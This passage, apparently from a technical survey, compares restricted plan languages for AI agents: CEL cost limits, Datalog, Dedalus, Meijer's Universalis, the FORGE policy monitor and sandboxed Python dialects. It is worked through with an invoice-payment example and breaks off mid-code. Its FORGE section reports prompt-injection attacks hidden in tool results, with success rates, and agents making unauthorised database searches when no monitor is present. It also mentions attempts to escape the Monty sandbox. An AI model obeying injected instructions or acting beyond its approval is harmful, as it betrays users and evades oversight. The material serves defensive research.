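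Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, uses static cost analysis in production. Its users can define new types of object and write rules for which values are valid. The rules are written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), in which every program is a single expression. CEL has no general loops or recursion, but operations such as `all` and `filter` go through the items of a list. The rules run inside the API server, the component that handles requests to change the system, so a slow rule could delay everyone's requests. Google (2023) says CEL's lack of Turing-completeness makes it possible to compute a worst-case cost for any expression.

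Costs are in abstract units that don't depend on the hardware. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a simple comparison costs 1 unit and writing out a list has a base cost of 40. Searching text for a regular expression costs roughly the length of the expression times the length of the text. Kubernetes estimates the cost of a rule when its author submits it, and counts the actual cost each time the rule runs. The published source code gives these limits:

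| Check | Limit in cost units |
|---|---|
| Estimate for one rule | 10 million |
| Estimate for all the rules of an object type | 100 million |
| Actual cost of one evaluation | 1 million, or about 0.1 seconds |
| Actual cost of all the rules for one object | 10 million, or about 1 second |

The limits on estimates come from Kubernetes version 0.29.6 of 2024, and the run-time limits from Kubernetes (2025), version 0.33.2. The documentation of May 2026 still describes both checks but gives no figures. If these figures still apply, a rule can pass the first check even when its estimate is ten times the run-time limit for a single evaluation. Google calls run-time rejections rare, but says that an object consisting almost entirely of one large list could cause one.

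An example in the Kubernetes documentation shows why sizes need to be declared. One field of an object holds a list of strings, and the rule `self.all(x, x.contains('a string'))` requires every item in the list to contain the text "a string".

Kubernetes rejects the rule because its estimated computation is more than 100 times the limit. With no declared sizes, the estimate uses the worst case for both the number of strings and their length. The author can fix this without changing the rule by adding `maxItems: 25` to the list and `maxLength: 10` to the strings. The rule then has at most 250 characters to search, and Kubernetes accepts it.

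Nesting also affects which rules Kubernetes accepts. It accepts a rule that every number in a list must equal 5, even if the list has no declared maximum length. It rejects the same rule for the inner lists in a list of lists, unless the author declares length limits.

An estimator can also miss a limit that is present. In *Unbounded CEL estimate on a string field bounded using allOf*, cbandy reported that Kubernetes rejected a rule about a string of at most 10 characters. The schema declared the maximum inside a construct called `allOf`, which the estimator ignored. Kubernetes accepted the rule when the schema also declared a looser maximum of 500 in the usual place.

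An agent's plan would need similar declarations for the results of its tools. If the invoice tool returns at most 200 invoices and the plan allows five payment attempts for each, the earlier formula gives a maximum of 2,401 calls, which is known before the plan starts. The interpreter also has to enforce the declared limit. Kubernetes can reject an object whose list is too long and leave its author to correct it, but a company with 201 unpaid invoices still has to pay them all, so the tool would have to return them in batches.

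### Costs that a count of operations leaves out

Kubernetes can estimate how much computation its rules will need because they run entirely inside the server. *KEP-2876* (2021), the proposal that introduced CEL to Kubernetes, leaves any check that needs a network request to separate programs. An agent's plan consists mostly of such requests, so a checker that counts each tool call as one unit misses most of the resources the plan uses.

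Time is the most obvious omission. The invoice plan can make 481 calls for forty invoices, and 200 of those are one-minute waits. If the bank is unavailable throughout, the waits add up to 3 hours and 20 minutes. The manager could take days to answer the forty questions. Measuring in advance how long a tool takes helps only if conditions are similar when the plan runs. Sahu and Williams found that one kernel function took 2.5 times as long on average when two processors used it at once. They also left out occasional readings 100 to 400 times higher than the normal worst case, which they suspected came from interrupts elsewhere in the system.

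An estimate of how much computation an expression needs can be meaningless if some functions have no assigned weights. Kubernetes developer cici37 (2024) reported in *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy* that one feature was running CEL without the weights for Kubernetes' own functions, so each check of a user's permissions counted as 1 unit. With the weights connected, an expression with more than two permission checks exceeded the run-time limit. If the limit was 1 million units, each check should have counted as more than 300,000.

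Providers usually charge for language model calls by the token, so calls vary in cost. Suppose a plan makes 100 model calls, and each one adds 1,000 tokens of new material. If each call reads only its own material, the total is 100,000 tokens. If each call also rereads everything before it, the total is 5.05 million. A formula that counts model calls, like the one for λ-RLM, would give the same result for both plans.

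Payments are similar, since one call to `pay` can transfer $10 or $10 million. Capping the number of payments limits total spending only if each payment also has a maximum. Forty payments capped at $5,000 each can total no more than $200,000.

A plan can run out of memory even if it takes very few steps. A loop that doubles a piece of text 40 times turns one character into about 1.1 trillion, roughly a terabyte. A checker that counts only the doubling operations would count 40, so it also has to track the size of each value, or the language has to limit sizes directly. Kubernetes, for instance, allows at most 5 kilobytes for an error message that a CEL expression generates.

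A checker can keep separate totals for time, tokens, money and memory, and multiply each by the same loop bounds. It needs a declared maximum for each resource for every tool. The interpreter then has to enforce those maximums while the plan runs, because a tool may exceed them. It can do this with time-outs, size limits and a run-time allowance, or fuel.

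## Datalog and other query languages with limited recursion

A Datalog program consists of facts and rules, and running it derives everything that follows from them. Datalog allows unrestricted recursion but guarantees that programs terminate by limiting the values they can work with, whereas LOOP and total functional languages guarantee termination by limiting repetition.

### The invoice rules, round by round

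These five facts describe one invoice:

```
invoice(i1, o17, 1500).
replaced(o17, o18).
replaced(o18, o19).
order(o19, 1500).
approved(i1).
```

Invoice i1 quotes purchase order 17 and asks for $1,500. Order 18 replaced order 17, and order 19 replaced order 18. Order 19 is for $1,500, and the manager has approved the invoice. The company's rules are:

```
version(O, O) :- invoice(I, O, A).
version(O, Q) :- version(O, P), replaced(P, Q).
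match(I)      :- invoice(I, O, A), version(O, P), order(P, A).
payable(I)    :- match(I), invoice(I, O, A), A <= 1000.
payable(I)    :- match(I), approved(I).
```

Capital letters are variables, `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The two `version` rules find an order and all its later replacements. The `match` rule uses `A` twice, so the invoice and the order must have the same amount.

A Datalog engine applies every rule to all the facts it has, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats:

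| Round | New fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | `version(o17, o17)` |
| 2 | `version(o17, o18)` |
| 3 | `version(o17, o19)` |
| 4 | `match(i1)` |
| 5 | `payable(i1)` |
| 6 | None |

The engine stops when a round of applying the rules adds no new facts. Logicians call the result a fixed point, and it is the same whatever order the rules are in.

The Python version of this plan ran forever if a clerk entered order 17 as the replacement for order 18. With that mistake in the facts, the third round of the Datalog program derives `version(o17, o17)`, which the engine already has, so it stops. It doesn't derive that the invoice is payable, because neither order has a recorded amount.

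### Why evaluation ends and how long it can take

A Datalog rule can combine existing values in new facts, but it cannot create a new value. So in a program with *n* values, a predicate (a named relation such as `version`) with *k* arguments can have at most *n*^*k* facts. The invoice program has six values, counting the 1,000 in the fourth rule, so it can derive at most 36 `version` facts, six `match` facts and six `payable` facts. Every round but the last adds at least one fact, so evaluation takes at most 49 rounds.

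The limit rises quickly. With 1,000 values, a predicate with three arguments can have a billion facts. Krötzsch (2016), in *Database Theory*, bounds the work by counting the ways to fill in a rule's variables. With *n* values, a rule with *m* variables can be filled in *n*^*m* ways, so the `match` rule, which has four variables, can be filled in a trillion ways with 1,000 values. Practical engines use indexes to skip most of these combinations.

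If the rules stay the same and only the data grows, the running time is therefore at most polynomial. If the rules can change too, it can be exponential in the size of the program. Krötzsch (2015), in *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages*, gives the theorem that both limits are tight, so no cleverer engine can avoid exponential time on every program. This short program shows how it can happen:

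```
count(0, 0, 0).
count(X, Y, 1) :- count(X, Y, 0).
count(X, 1, 0) :- count(X, 0, 1).
count(1, 0, 0) :- count(0, 1, 1).
```

A Datalog program can count in binary from 000 to 111, adding one fact per round and ending with eight facts. A version with 40 columns needs only 41 lines, but it derives about 1.1 trillion facts, which takes nearly 13 days at a million facts a second.

A company that writes its rules once can rely on the polynomial limit, but an agent that writes new rules for every request could produce the 40-column counter, so its checker needs a further restriction. Limiting the number of variables in each rule is enough, because it bounds the exponent in Krötzsch's count.

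### Negation in layers

The `match` rule has a flaw. It accepts any version of an order, so an invoice could match an amount that the company has since amended. The rule should consider only orders without a replacement, which requires the word "not":

```
old(P)   :- replaced(P, Q).
match(I) :- invoice(I, O, A), version(O, P), order(P, A), not old(P).
```

The engine must now find every `old` order before it applies the `match` rule. Otherwise it could accept an order in one round and derive in the next that the order is `old`.

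Some uses of "not" have no sensible order of evaluation. For example, the rule `pay(I) :- invoice(I, O, A), not pay(I)` makes `pay(I)` true for an invoice if and only if `pay(I)` is false. Stratified negation excludes such rules by requiring that no predicate depend on its own negation, even indirectly. The engine can then sort the predicates into layers and finish each layer before it starts the next. There are finitely many layers and each one terminates, so the program terminates.

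Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false. For an agent, `not approved(i1)` therefore holds whether the manager has refused or hasn't answered yet.

### How new values bring back endless programs

The guarantee depends on the set of values staying finite. Suppose the company wrote a rule for late fees:

```
owed(I, A + 50) :- owed(I, A).
```

If a rule adds $50 to a debt and can apply to its own result, the engine will derive $1,550 from a debt of $1,500, then $1,600, and never stop. Comparisons such as `A <= 1000` are harmless because they only test existing values. Arithmetic is also harmless if no result can feed back into the rule that produced it.

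Function symbols, which build larger values out of smaller ones, cause the same problem. A rule that turns any `X` into `s(X)` produces `s(0)`, `s(s(0))` and so on. Such nested values can represent a Turing machine's memory, and rules can represent its steps, so logic programs with function symbols are Turing-complete. For this reason, the survey *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, by Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, concentrates on decidable forms such as Datalog.

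SQL, the standard language for databases, originally had no recursion. A query without it always ends, but it cannot follow a chain of replaced orders of unknown length. The programmer has to write one more join for each possible step. The 1999 standard added recursion through the construct `WITH RECURSIVE`, which also permits arithmetic:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE n(x) AS (
  SELECT 1
  UNION ALL
  SELECT x + 1 FROM n
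)
SELECT x FROM n;
```

This query counts upwards forever. Recursive SQL can also run forever without arithmetic, because `UNION ALL` keeps duplicate rows. A query that uses it to follow the clerk's circular chain would keep adding orders 17 and 18. With plain `UNION`, the database discards duplicates and the query ends, as in Datalog.

### Comparing a plan with a policy

A company might want to check in advance that its policy allows every payment a plan could make. If the plan and the policy are both Datalog programs, this means checking containment, which holds if the plan's answers are always a subset of the policy's, whatever the facts. For a particular set of facts, an engine can run both programs and compare the results. Before the invoices arrive, a checker has to consider every possible set of facts.

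Shmueli (1993) is a primary source for the result that no algorithm can decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Containment must then be undecidable as well, since checking it in both directions would settle equivalence. The difficulty is that recursive rules can act as a grammar. If facts label the links between points `a` or `b`, the following rules find paths with some number of `a` links followed by the same number of `b` links:

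```
s(X, Z) :- a(X, Y), b(Y, Z).
s(X, Z) :- a(X, Y), s(Y, W), b(W, Z).
```

Other rules can describe other grammars of this type, and no algorithm can always tell whether one grammar generates every sentence that another does. *Undecidable Optimization Problems for Database Logic Programs* (Gaifman et al., 1993) proved that it is also undecidable whether a program's recursion can be eliminated.

Containment becomes decidable if the policy has neither recursion nor negation, even if the plan is recursive, but checking it can still take a very long time. According to *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (2014), the problem is complete for doubly exponential time if the policy is a plain list of alternative patterns, and for triply exponential time if it is a non-recursive Datalog program. A doubly exponential limit such as 2^(2^*n*) exceeds 10¹⁹ at *n* = 6. These are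 worst cases, and small policies may be much easier to check.

Even without recursion, negation can make it impossible for an algorithm to compare two queries. A checker can always compare two SQL queries that only select and join rows. But full SQL has negation, and a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary full SQL query ever returns a row.

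### Conclusions without an order of action

Datalog's greatest weakness as a plan language is that it derives conclusions but does not carry out actions. The comma between two conditions means "and", so it does not put them in order. Rules could derive that the company should pay an invoice and archive it, but they cannot make the payment happen first.

Calling tools directly from Datalog rules is risky because an engine may evaluate the same rule several times or reorder its conditions to save work. This is safe when rules only derive conclusions, since repeating a conclusion changes nothing, but a repeated call to `pay` could transfer the money twice.

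These omissions matter in practice. *FAVA* (2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public software projects. It found that permissions were rarely static and depended heavily on the current state and the order of execution.

### Leaving the actions to an executor

One repair is to have the rules derive a set of required actions and leave a separate program, the executor, to perform them. The executor adds each result to the facts and runs the rules again:

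```
ask(I) :- match(I), invoice(I, O, A), A > 1000, not answered(I).
pay(I) :- payable(I), not paid(I).
```

For an invoice of $1,500, the first run derives `ask(i1)`. The executor asks the manager and records her answer. If she approves, the second run derives `pay(i1)`, and once the executor records the payment, a third run derives no further action.

Each run is certain to end, but the executor may keep starting new runs forever. If the bank never responds, no `paid` fact appears and every run derives `pay(i1)` again. This endless retry loop is in the executor rather than the plan. The executor also determines the order of actions that the rules derive together, so a reviewer who reads only the rules cannot see that order.

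Money and permissions that run out cause another problem. If an account holds $2,000, a rule that considers two $1,500 invoices separately will derive both payments, because each is affordable on its own. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, designed a separate policy language for permissions that earlier calls use up. They point out that even widening a permission can break a plan. Suppose an agent may make one payment to Acme and one to Bolt, and each payment uses up the first permission that fits. If an administrator widens the Acme permission to cover any supplier, a payment to Bolt can use it up, and a later payment to Acme then fails because only the Bolt permission is left.

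Their checker compares the old and new permissions before a change takes effect. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The method assumes that calls happen one at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies.

### Adding time to the rules

Dedalus, a version of Datalog for network protocols, gives every fact a time. As *Optimizing Distributed Protocols with Query Rewrites* (2024) explains, a rule can combine facts only if they hold at the same moment and place. Its conclusion may hold at that moment, at the next one, or, for a message to another computer, at some unknown later moment. In the notation of *Declarative Programming for Microcontrollers* (2019), which adapts Dedalus to small Arduino circuit boards, `@next` marks a conclusion for the next moment:

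```
asked(I)@next :- ask(I).
asked(I)@next :- asked(I).
pay(I)        :- asked(I), approved(I), not paid(I).
paid(I)@next  :- pay(I).
paid(I)@next  :- paid(I).
```

Facts last for a single moment unless a rule renews them, as the second and fifth rules do. The payment cannot come before the question, because `asked` holds only from the moment after `ask`. The plan can also wait for the manager's reply, which a rule could read in the same way that the Arduino version's input rules read a sensor or a clock. If she approves at moment 40, the plan pays at that moment, and from moment 41 the `paid` fact prevents a second payment.

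Dedalus adds order and waiting, but its programs are no longer guaranteed to end. Time has no last value, and the program above renews `asked` forever. Dedalus also lets a program copy the time into its data, which provides an unlimited supply of new values without any arithmetic. *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) sketches a proof that Dedalus can therefore simulate any Turing machine. If designers forbid that copying, only finitely many combinations of facts are possible, so a plan amounts to a state machine, which has order built in. The machine may be enormous, since 48 possible facts allow 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 281 trillion.

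Other extensions let a rule's conditions refer to a length of time, such as the last 24 hours. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection, describes one such language, DatalogMTL, and an engine for it from the Bank of Italy and TU Wien.

### Meijer's plan language

*Virtual Machinations* (Meijer, 2024) describes plans as rules within English sentences. The plans look like Datalog but are closer to Prolog, an older and more powerful logic language. To find the weather in a city, a plan calls one tool for the city's coordinates, another for the address of the forecast, and a third to fetch it. Each call needs the result of the one before, so the interpreter works strictly from left to right. The comma between calls therefore means "then", which solves Datalog's problem with order.

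The language gives up Datalog's guarantees in exchange. Rules can do arithmetic and take apart nested data. The article does not forbid a rule from calling itself, and it mentions non-termination as one reason a run might have no result. For example, given the `version` rules from the invoice example, standard Prolog would find all three versions of order 17 and then search forever for a fourth.

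If a tool call fails, Meijer's interpreter backtracks and has the model try another step. Prolog can discard a failed line of reasoning because reasoning has no outside effects, but backtracking past a payment does not return the money.

By 2025 the language had been named Universalis and had more built-in structure. In *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI*, Meijer replaces loops with automatic repetition over collections. For example, a plan can call `toPdf`, which converts one file, on a list of files, and the interpreter applies it to each file in turn. Plans that repeat work only in this way terminate under the same conditions as SPA's step lists.

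Meijer checks a plan's safety with a containment test, which compares a table of everything the plan might do with a table of everything the business rules allow. One of his examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for $1. The plan's table lists possible customers, models and prices, and the solver searches it for a price below the minimum. If the solver can prove that no such row exists, the plan may run. Otherwise, the system discards the plan and requests another. Meijer recommends the method partly because the proofs are automatic. Automatic proof is plausible for short rules without recursion, but no solver can always decide containment for recursive plans and policies.

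Meijer reports no experiments with the language and acknowledged in 2025 that the effect of written plans on an agent's performance had "not been formally measured".

### Datalog rules for ordinary agents

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, did run experiments, with rules that govern an agent's actions and leave its planning alone. Their monitor, FORGE, stops each action before it takes effect and asks a Datalog engine for a verdict. The facts record every message, tool call and result, and which earlier events each one may depend on. A simplified policy against leaks reads:

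```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends(E, F), tainted(F).
deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

Similar rules define `secret`. If an agent reads a stranger's document and then a confidential file, an email that depends on both inherits both labels, and the monitor blocks the email if the recipient is outside the company. The rules must be recursive because any number of messages may come between the document and the email.

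Administrators can write the rules themselves or have a language model translate them from English. The translation is not guaranteed to be correct, so Palumbo and colleagues require people to validate the rules before use.

They tested two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in tool results. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. All four set-ups in this table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

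| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Datalog: no important actions after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Datalog: check the origin of each action and its arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Both Datalog policies ran on the same engine, so the rules affected usefulness far more than the language did. Even under the better policy, the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

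The results were more favourable on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. Palumbo and colleagues translated the benchmark's policies into Datalog and tested three models. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5% on airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The gains came almost entirely from tasks where the monitor blocked an action. When this happens, the monitor returns the reason, so the agent can correct its mistake.

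With 32 agents running at once, the monitor typically reached a verdict in 0.19 milliseconds. This fits the theory, since the rules stay fixed and only the facts grow. However, FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, for example to process text or run a classifier. Datalog's guarantee would fail if a recursive rule could keep getting new values from such a function. The language also has no built-in notion of time, so a policy's author has to track timestamps to limit payments per hour.

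FORGE can enforce the order of actions by checking what has already happened. In a third experiment, a team of agents looked up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. The policy required a supervisor's approval before each agent's first search. The agents made 40 unauthorised searches in 15 trials without the monitor and none with it, and all 15 answers with the monitor were still correct. But the rules could only reject a search that came too early, so an agent would try to search, be refused, ask for approval and try again. These extra steps helped raise the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

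## Restricted Python dialects and their interpreters

Restricted Python dialects keep the notation of ordinary Python but leave out some of its constructs. More people can review a plan written this way, because few programmers have used Datalog or a total functional language. The planner can also draw on the large amount of Python in its training data. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a guide to its agent library smolagents, models write better tool calls in code than in JSON. Code makes it easy to nest one action inside another, or to keep a result such as an image in a variable.

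Pydantic, a software company, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare the weather in London and Paris using three tools. The task took four model calls and 12.2 seconds when the model called the tools directly, and two model calls and 9.1 seconds when it wrote one Python program. This was a single run of a single task, and the saving came from writing a program, not from restricting the language.

### From text to tool call

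A restricted interpreter first parses the plan, which turns the text into a syntax tree. Each construct becomes a node with its parts below it. The endless payment loop, without its error handling, becomes:

```
While
  condition: True
  body:
    Call
      function: pay
      arguments: invoice.supplier, total
```

A filter then visits the nodes in turn and rejects the plan if it finds one whose type isn't on a list of permitted types. If the language has no `while`, the filter rejects this plan at the first node. Searching the text for "while" would be less reliable, since the word could appear in a message to the manager.

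Recursion is harder to find, because a function that calls itself contains only an ordinary call node. A checker can work out which functions call which and reject any circle, but Python also lets a program pass one function to another:

```python
def again(f, number):
    return f(f, number)

again(again, 17)
```

A function that receives itself as an argument can call itself forever without its body ever mentioning its own name. Starlark interpreters therefore check for recursion while a program runs, and stop with an error when a function calls itself. For an agent's plan that may be too late, since earlier steps may already have paid some invoices. A plan checker could find all recursion before the plan runs if the language also banned passing functions as values.

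The interpreter evaluates code that passes the filter. At each function call, it looks up the name among the plan's own functions, a few built-in ones, and the tools supplied by the host, the program in which the interpreter runs. Any other name causes an error. Pydantic's documentation for *monty*, an interpreter described below, gives the example plan `data = get_data(3)` followed by `data * 2`. The interpreter pauses at the call and passes the name `get_data` and the argument 3 to the host. The host returns 21, and the plan resumes and returns 42. The plan never accesses the network or the disk directly, and the host can refuse a call or ask a person first.

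An interpreter that evaluates each operation can also record information about the values. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, uses such an interpreter to track where each value came from.

The interpreter also needs to filter attribute access. In ordinary Python, code can follow attributes from any value to its class, and from there to nearly every other class in the running program, including some that can open files. Blocking `import` and `open` therefore achieves little if the plan can read every attribute.

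### Four designs compared

Starlark is the language of Bazel, Google's tool for building large software projects. AshPL is the plan language of Elicit, a company that makes an AI assistant for scientific research. Monty is Pydantic's Python subset for code that models write. The local executor in smolagents runs model-written code inside the developer's Python program.

| Construct | Starlark in Bazel | AshPL | Monty | smolagents local executor |
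|---|---|---|---|---|
| `while` loops | No | No endless loops | Yes | Yes |
| Recursion | No | No unbounded recursion | Yes, to 1,000 nested calls by default | Yes |
| Classes | No; `struct` makes simple records | Not described | Yes, with some features missing | Yes |
| Imports | No; `load` reads other Starlark files | Not described | Some standard modules, no outside packages | Only modules on the developer's list |
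| Changing existing values | Lists and dictionaries, until their file has finished loading | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits while running | Optional step limit in the Go version | Not described | Tool calls and recursion always; time and memory optional | Number of operations; time, unless switched off |
| Turing-complete | No | No | Yes, apart from the limits | Yes, apart from the limits |

Starlark and AshPL restrict what a plan can compute. Monty and the smolagents executor allow almost any computation, but they restrict what the plan can access and stop it if it runs too long.

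### Starlark

Removing `while` and recursion from Python does not make every program end. This loop adds an item to the list on each pass, so it never reaches the end of the list:

```python
for invoice in invoices:
    invoices.append(invoice)
```

According to Bazel's *Starlark Language*, Starlark closes this gap by making it an error to change a collection while looping over it. It also leaves out generators, which are Python functions that produce items one at a time, possibly without end.

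Once a Starlark file has finished loading, nothing can change the values it defined. Bazel needs this rule because it processes many files in parallel, but it would be useful to an agent too. If a plan loaded a company's list of approved suppliers from another file, any attempt to add a supplier would fail. *starlark pyo3*, a package for running Starlark from Python, lists further design principles: the same code always gives the same result, and programs cannot access files, the network or the clock. Two runs of the same plan could therefore differ only if the tools returned different results.

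The invoice plan looks like this in Starlark style:

```python
def current_order(number):
    for step in range(20):
        order = get_order(number)
        if not order.replaced_by:
            return order
        number = order.replaced_by
    return None

def settle(invoice):
    total = invoice.total_cents
    order = current_order(invoice.order_number)
    if order == None or order.amount_cents != total:
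        return "no match"
    if total > 100000 and not ask_manager(invoice):
        return "not approved"
    for attempt in range(5):
        if pay(invoice.supplier, total) == "paid":
            return "paid"
        wait(60)
    return "bank unavailable"

def main():
    return [settle(invoice) for invoice in list_unpaid_invoices()]
```

A loop of at most 20 passes replaces the recursion in `current_order`. If a clerk has created a circular chain of orders, the search stops after 20 lookups and the plan reports that the invoice doesn't match. Another bounded loop replaces the endless retry. The main loop is now inside a function, because Starlark doesn't allow `for` statements outside one.

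Some of the changes affect the tools. Starlark has no `try` or `except`, so the plan cannot recover from an error, and `pay` has to return "bank unavailable" as an ordinary result. Starlark also has no `eval`, so the invoice service has to supply the total as a number. Bazel's list of supported types includes whole numbers but no decimals, so the plan counts in cents. Bazel limits whole numbers to 32 bits, so a total above $21,474,836.47 would cause an error.

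For forty invoices, the plan can now make up to 1,241 tool calls. The earlier version could make 481, but it relied on a tool that found the latest order in one call.

The README of *Starlark in Rust*, an early implementation, calls Starlark non-Turing-complete, but Google's *Starlark in Go* explains that some programs can still run forever. For example, a program can put a list inside itself with `x.append(x)`, and a built-in operation that works through the list and everything in it may then never finish. Google's test files show that the Go interpreter can also run with recursion switched on, which removes the main restriction. A company that depends on Starlark's guarantees has to check its interpreter and settings.

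The Go version of Starlark can limit the number of steps a program runs. Drone, a system for building and testing software, sets this limit to 50,000 by default. The step count is the same on every run, but like other counts of operations, it doesn't account for slow functions or very large values. The interpreter has no overall memory limit. Google recommends running untrusted Starlark in a separate process and using the operating system to limit its time and memory.

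### AshPL

Anthropic (2026) lists a talk from its developer conference about a research assistant in which one component writes a plan in a "custom Turing-incomplete programming language", another interprets it, and a set of models carries out the individual tasks. The listing doesn't name the company or language, but AI Learning's *Trustworthy Agentic Workflows with a Custom DSL*, a tutorial based on the recording, identifies the speaker as James Brady of Elicit and the language as AshPL. Elicit (2025) says only that its research agent turns a prompt into "a systematic program, then executes that program".

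The remaining details are second-hand, from the tutorial. AshPL looks like Python, but a program cannot change a value once it exists, and the interpreter rejects forbidden constructs before execution. The tutorial says both that the language excludes infinite loops and that it has a "no-loops" rule, so it is unclear whether plans can contain bounded loops. The tutorial also claims that a reader can list every step before the plan runs. If a plan can loop over search results, a reader can know in advance what kinds of step it will take, but not how many.

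The interpreter stores each task's result under a code computed from the function's name and arguments. When the same call recurs, it returns the stored result without running the task. If a researcher screens 500 papers and then changes the question that the agent asks about the selected ones, the interpreter reuses the screening results, which might change by chance if a model judged the papers again. The interpreter also records every action in a permanent event log, so an auditor can trace a claim back to the papers behind it.

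Storing results suits literature research, but it would break the invoice plan. If the first call to `pay` returned "bank unavailable", the next four attempts would have the same name and arguments, so the interpreter would return the stored failure each time without contacting the bank. If a supplier sent two separate invoices for $1,500, the interpreter would pay the first and return the stored "paid" for the second without paying it. An interpreter that reuses results needs a record of which tools only read information and whether their answers can go out of date.

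### Monty

Monty accepts both `while` loops and recursion. One example in Pydantic's documentation computes Fibonacci numbers with a recursive function, and another shows the time limit stopping `while True: pass` after 20 milliseconds. Monty's language is therefore Turing-complete apart from the limits on each run.

Pydantic wrote the Monty interpreter from scratch in Rust instead of restricting the standard Python interpreter. A plan starts with no access to anything, and the developer grants it access to one function at a time. Before running a plan, Monty can check that the plan calls those functions with the right argument types. While a plan waits for a tool, the host can save the plan's whole state in a few kilobytes and resume it later, even on another machine. That would suit an invoice plan that waits days for a manager's approval.

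According to Pydantic's *Resource Limits*, Monty's time and memory limits are optional, but each session is limited by default to 1,000 requests to the host, including tool calls. Developers can change this number but cannot remove the limit. The time limit excludes time spent running tools, so a one-second limit would not end the original plan's retry loop, which spends almost all its time waiting for the bank. The request limit would end the loop after about 500 payment attempts and 500 one-minute waits, which would take more than eight hours. Monty would then stop the whole plan, leaving the remaining invoices unpaid. The Starlark version stops trying to pay an invoice after five attempts and goes on to the next.

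Limits can also take effect late. According to Pydantic's *Resource limits*, a more technical page, the interpreter reads the clock only at intervals, and some built-in operations can run for a long time between readings. This code builds a small value that takes very long to compare:

```python
x = (1, 1)
for i in range(40):
    x = (x, x)
```

Each pass creates a pair that contains the previous pair twice. Comparing two values built this way takes more than a trillion steps, and Monty doesn't check the time until the comparison finishes. The host needs a separate deadline, after which it kills the process.

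Plans that look like Python can also behave differently from Python. In this example, the planner defines what it means for a `Match` to count as true:

```python
class Match:
    def __init__(self, order, total):
        self.ok = order.amount == total
    def __bool__(self):
        return self.ok

if Match(order, total):
    pay(invoice.supplier, total)
```

The plan pays only if the amounts agree when it runs in ordinary Python, but it always pays in Monty, which ignores `__bool__` without raising an error and treats every object of a user-defined class as true. Pydantic's *Limitations* documents this behavior, but a reviewer who knows only ordinary Python would approve the plan.

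Monty's subset is also growing. Pydantic's policy on missing features is "if LLMs want it, we'll add it". An earlier page, *The Python Subset*, says that Monty has no `eval`, `exec`, `match` statements or class inheritance, but the later *Limitations* page lists all four as available. Adding `eval` presumably brings back the dangers it has in ordinary Python, although a supplier's text still couldn't call a tool that the developer hadn't provided. Anyone who relies on a feature's absence for safety has to check at every upgrade that it is still missing.

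Pydantic calls Monty experimental and says that several people seem to have tried to break out of it without success. For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code examine a recent release in May 2026. The agent found that unsupported features generally produced clean errors and did not let code escape into the host. Neither the reported attempts nor the agent's examination is a formal security audit.

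Monty's main selling point is speed. Pydantic's *Monty* gives the developer's own timings:

| System | New sandbox | Ten commands in an existing sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, on the same machine | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Docker container, on the same machine | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Remote sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide, a version of Python for browsers | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The comparison favours Monty in two ways. Monty takes its sandbox from a pool that is already running, while the others start from scratch. In the ten-command test, Monty keeps its state between commands, while the others rerun all the earlier commands each time, for a total of 55 command executions. Pydantic's launch article reported a lower start-up time of 0.004 milliseconds for code running directly inside the host program without type checking. Type checking raised the time to 4.8 milliseconds.

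Start-up time makes little difference to an agent that runs one program per request. In Pydantic's weather example, starting a Docker container would have added about 2% to the total time of 9.1 seconds. Start-up time matters more if an agent runs many short programs or a company serves many users at once.

### The smolagents executor

The local executor in smolagents walks through the syntax tree and carries out one operation at a time. It raises an error for any operation it doesn't define, and stops after 10 million operations by default. Plans can import only the modules the developer lists. A listed module can still give access to other modules that it uses, so the executor also blocks submodules with names that match a list of dangerous patterns.

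Unlike Monty, the executor runs inside the standard Python interpreter and handles ordinary Python objects. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* says that it "is not a security sandbox" and recommends running untrusted code elsewhere, for example in a container. Even permitted operations can cause harm. In an example from Hugging Face's other guide, a developer allows an image-processing package, and a plan could then fill the hard drive by saving thousands of images.

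### Repair by error message

An earlier Hugging Face interpreter did not support `while` loops. In *Agents Notebook*, the user Awillia91 posted a case in which a model wrote a loop that requested new captions for a picture until one had at least 35 words. The interpreter stopped with the message "While is not supported". A warning in the same post shows that the captioning model could produce at most 20 tokens, so a 35-word caption was impossible and the loop would never have ended.

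Agents can now often deal with errors from unsupported language features themselves. In *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) argued that Monty's lack of classes at the time was not a problem, because a model that gets an error message about it can try a different approach. He gave no figures for how often this works. AI Learning describes a similar loop for AshPL, in which the planner redrafts its plan until it is valid.

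A current example is `yield`, which Python uses to write generators. A planner might use it to select the invoices that match their orders:

```python
def matching(invoices):
    for invoice in invoices:
        if get_order(invoice.order_number).amount == invoice.total:
            yield invoice
```

Monty rejects this before any code runs. The model reads the error and writes a version that collects the invoices in a list:

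```python
def matching(invoices):
    found = []
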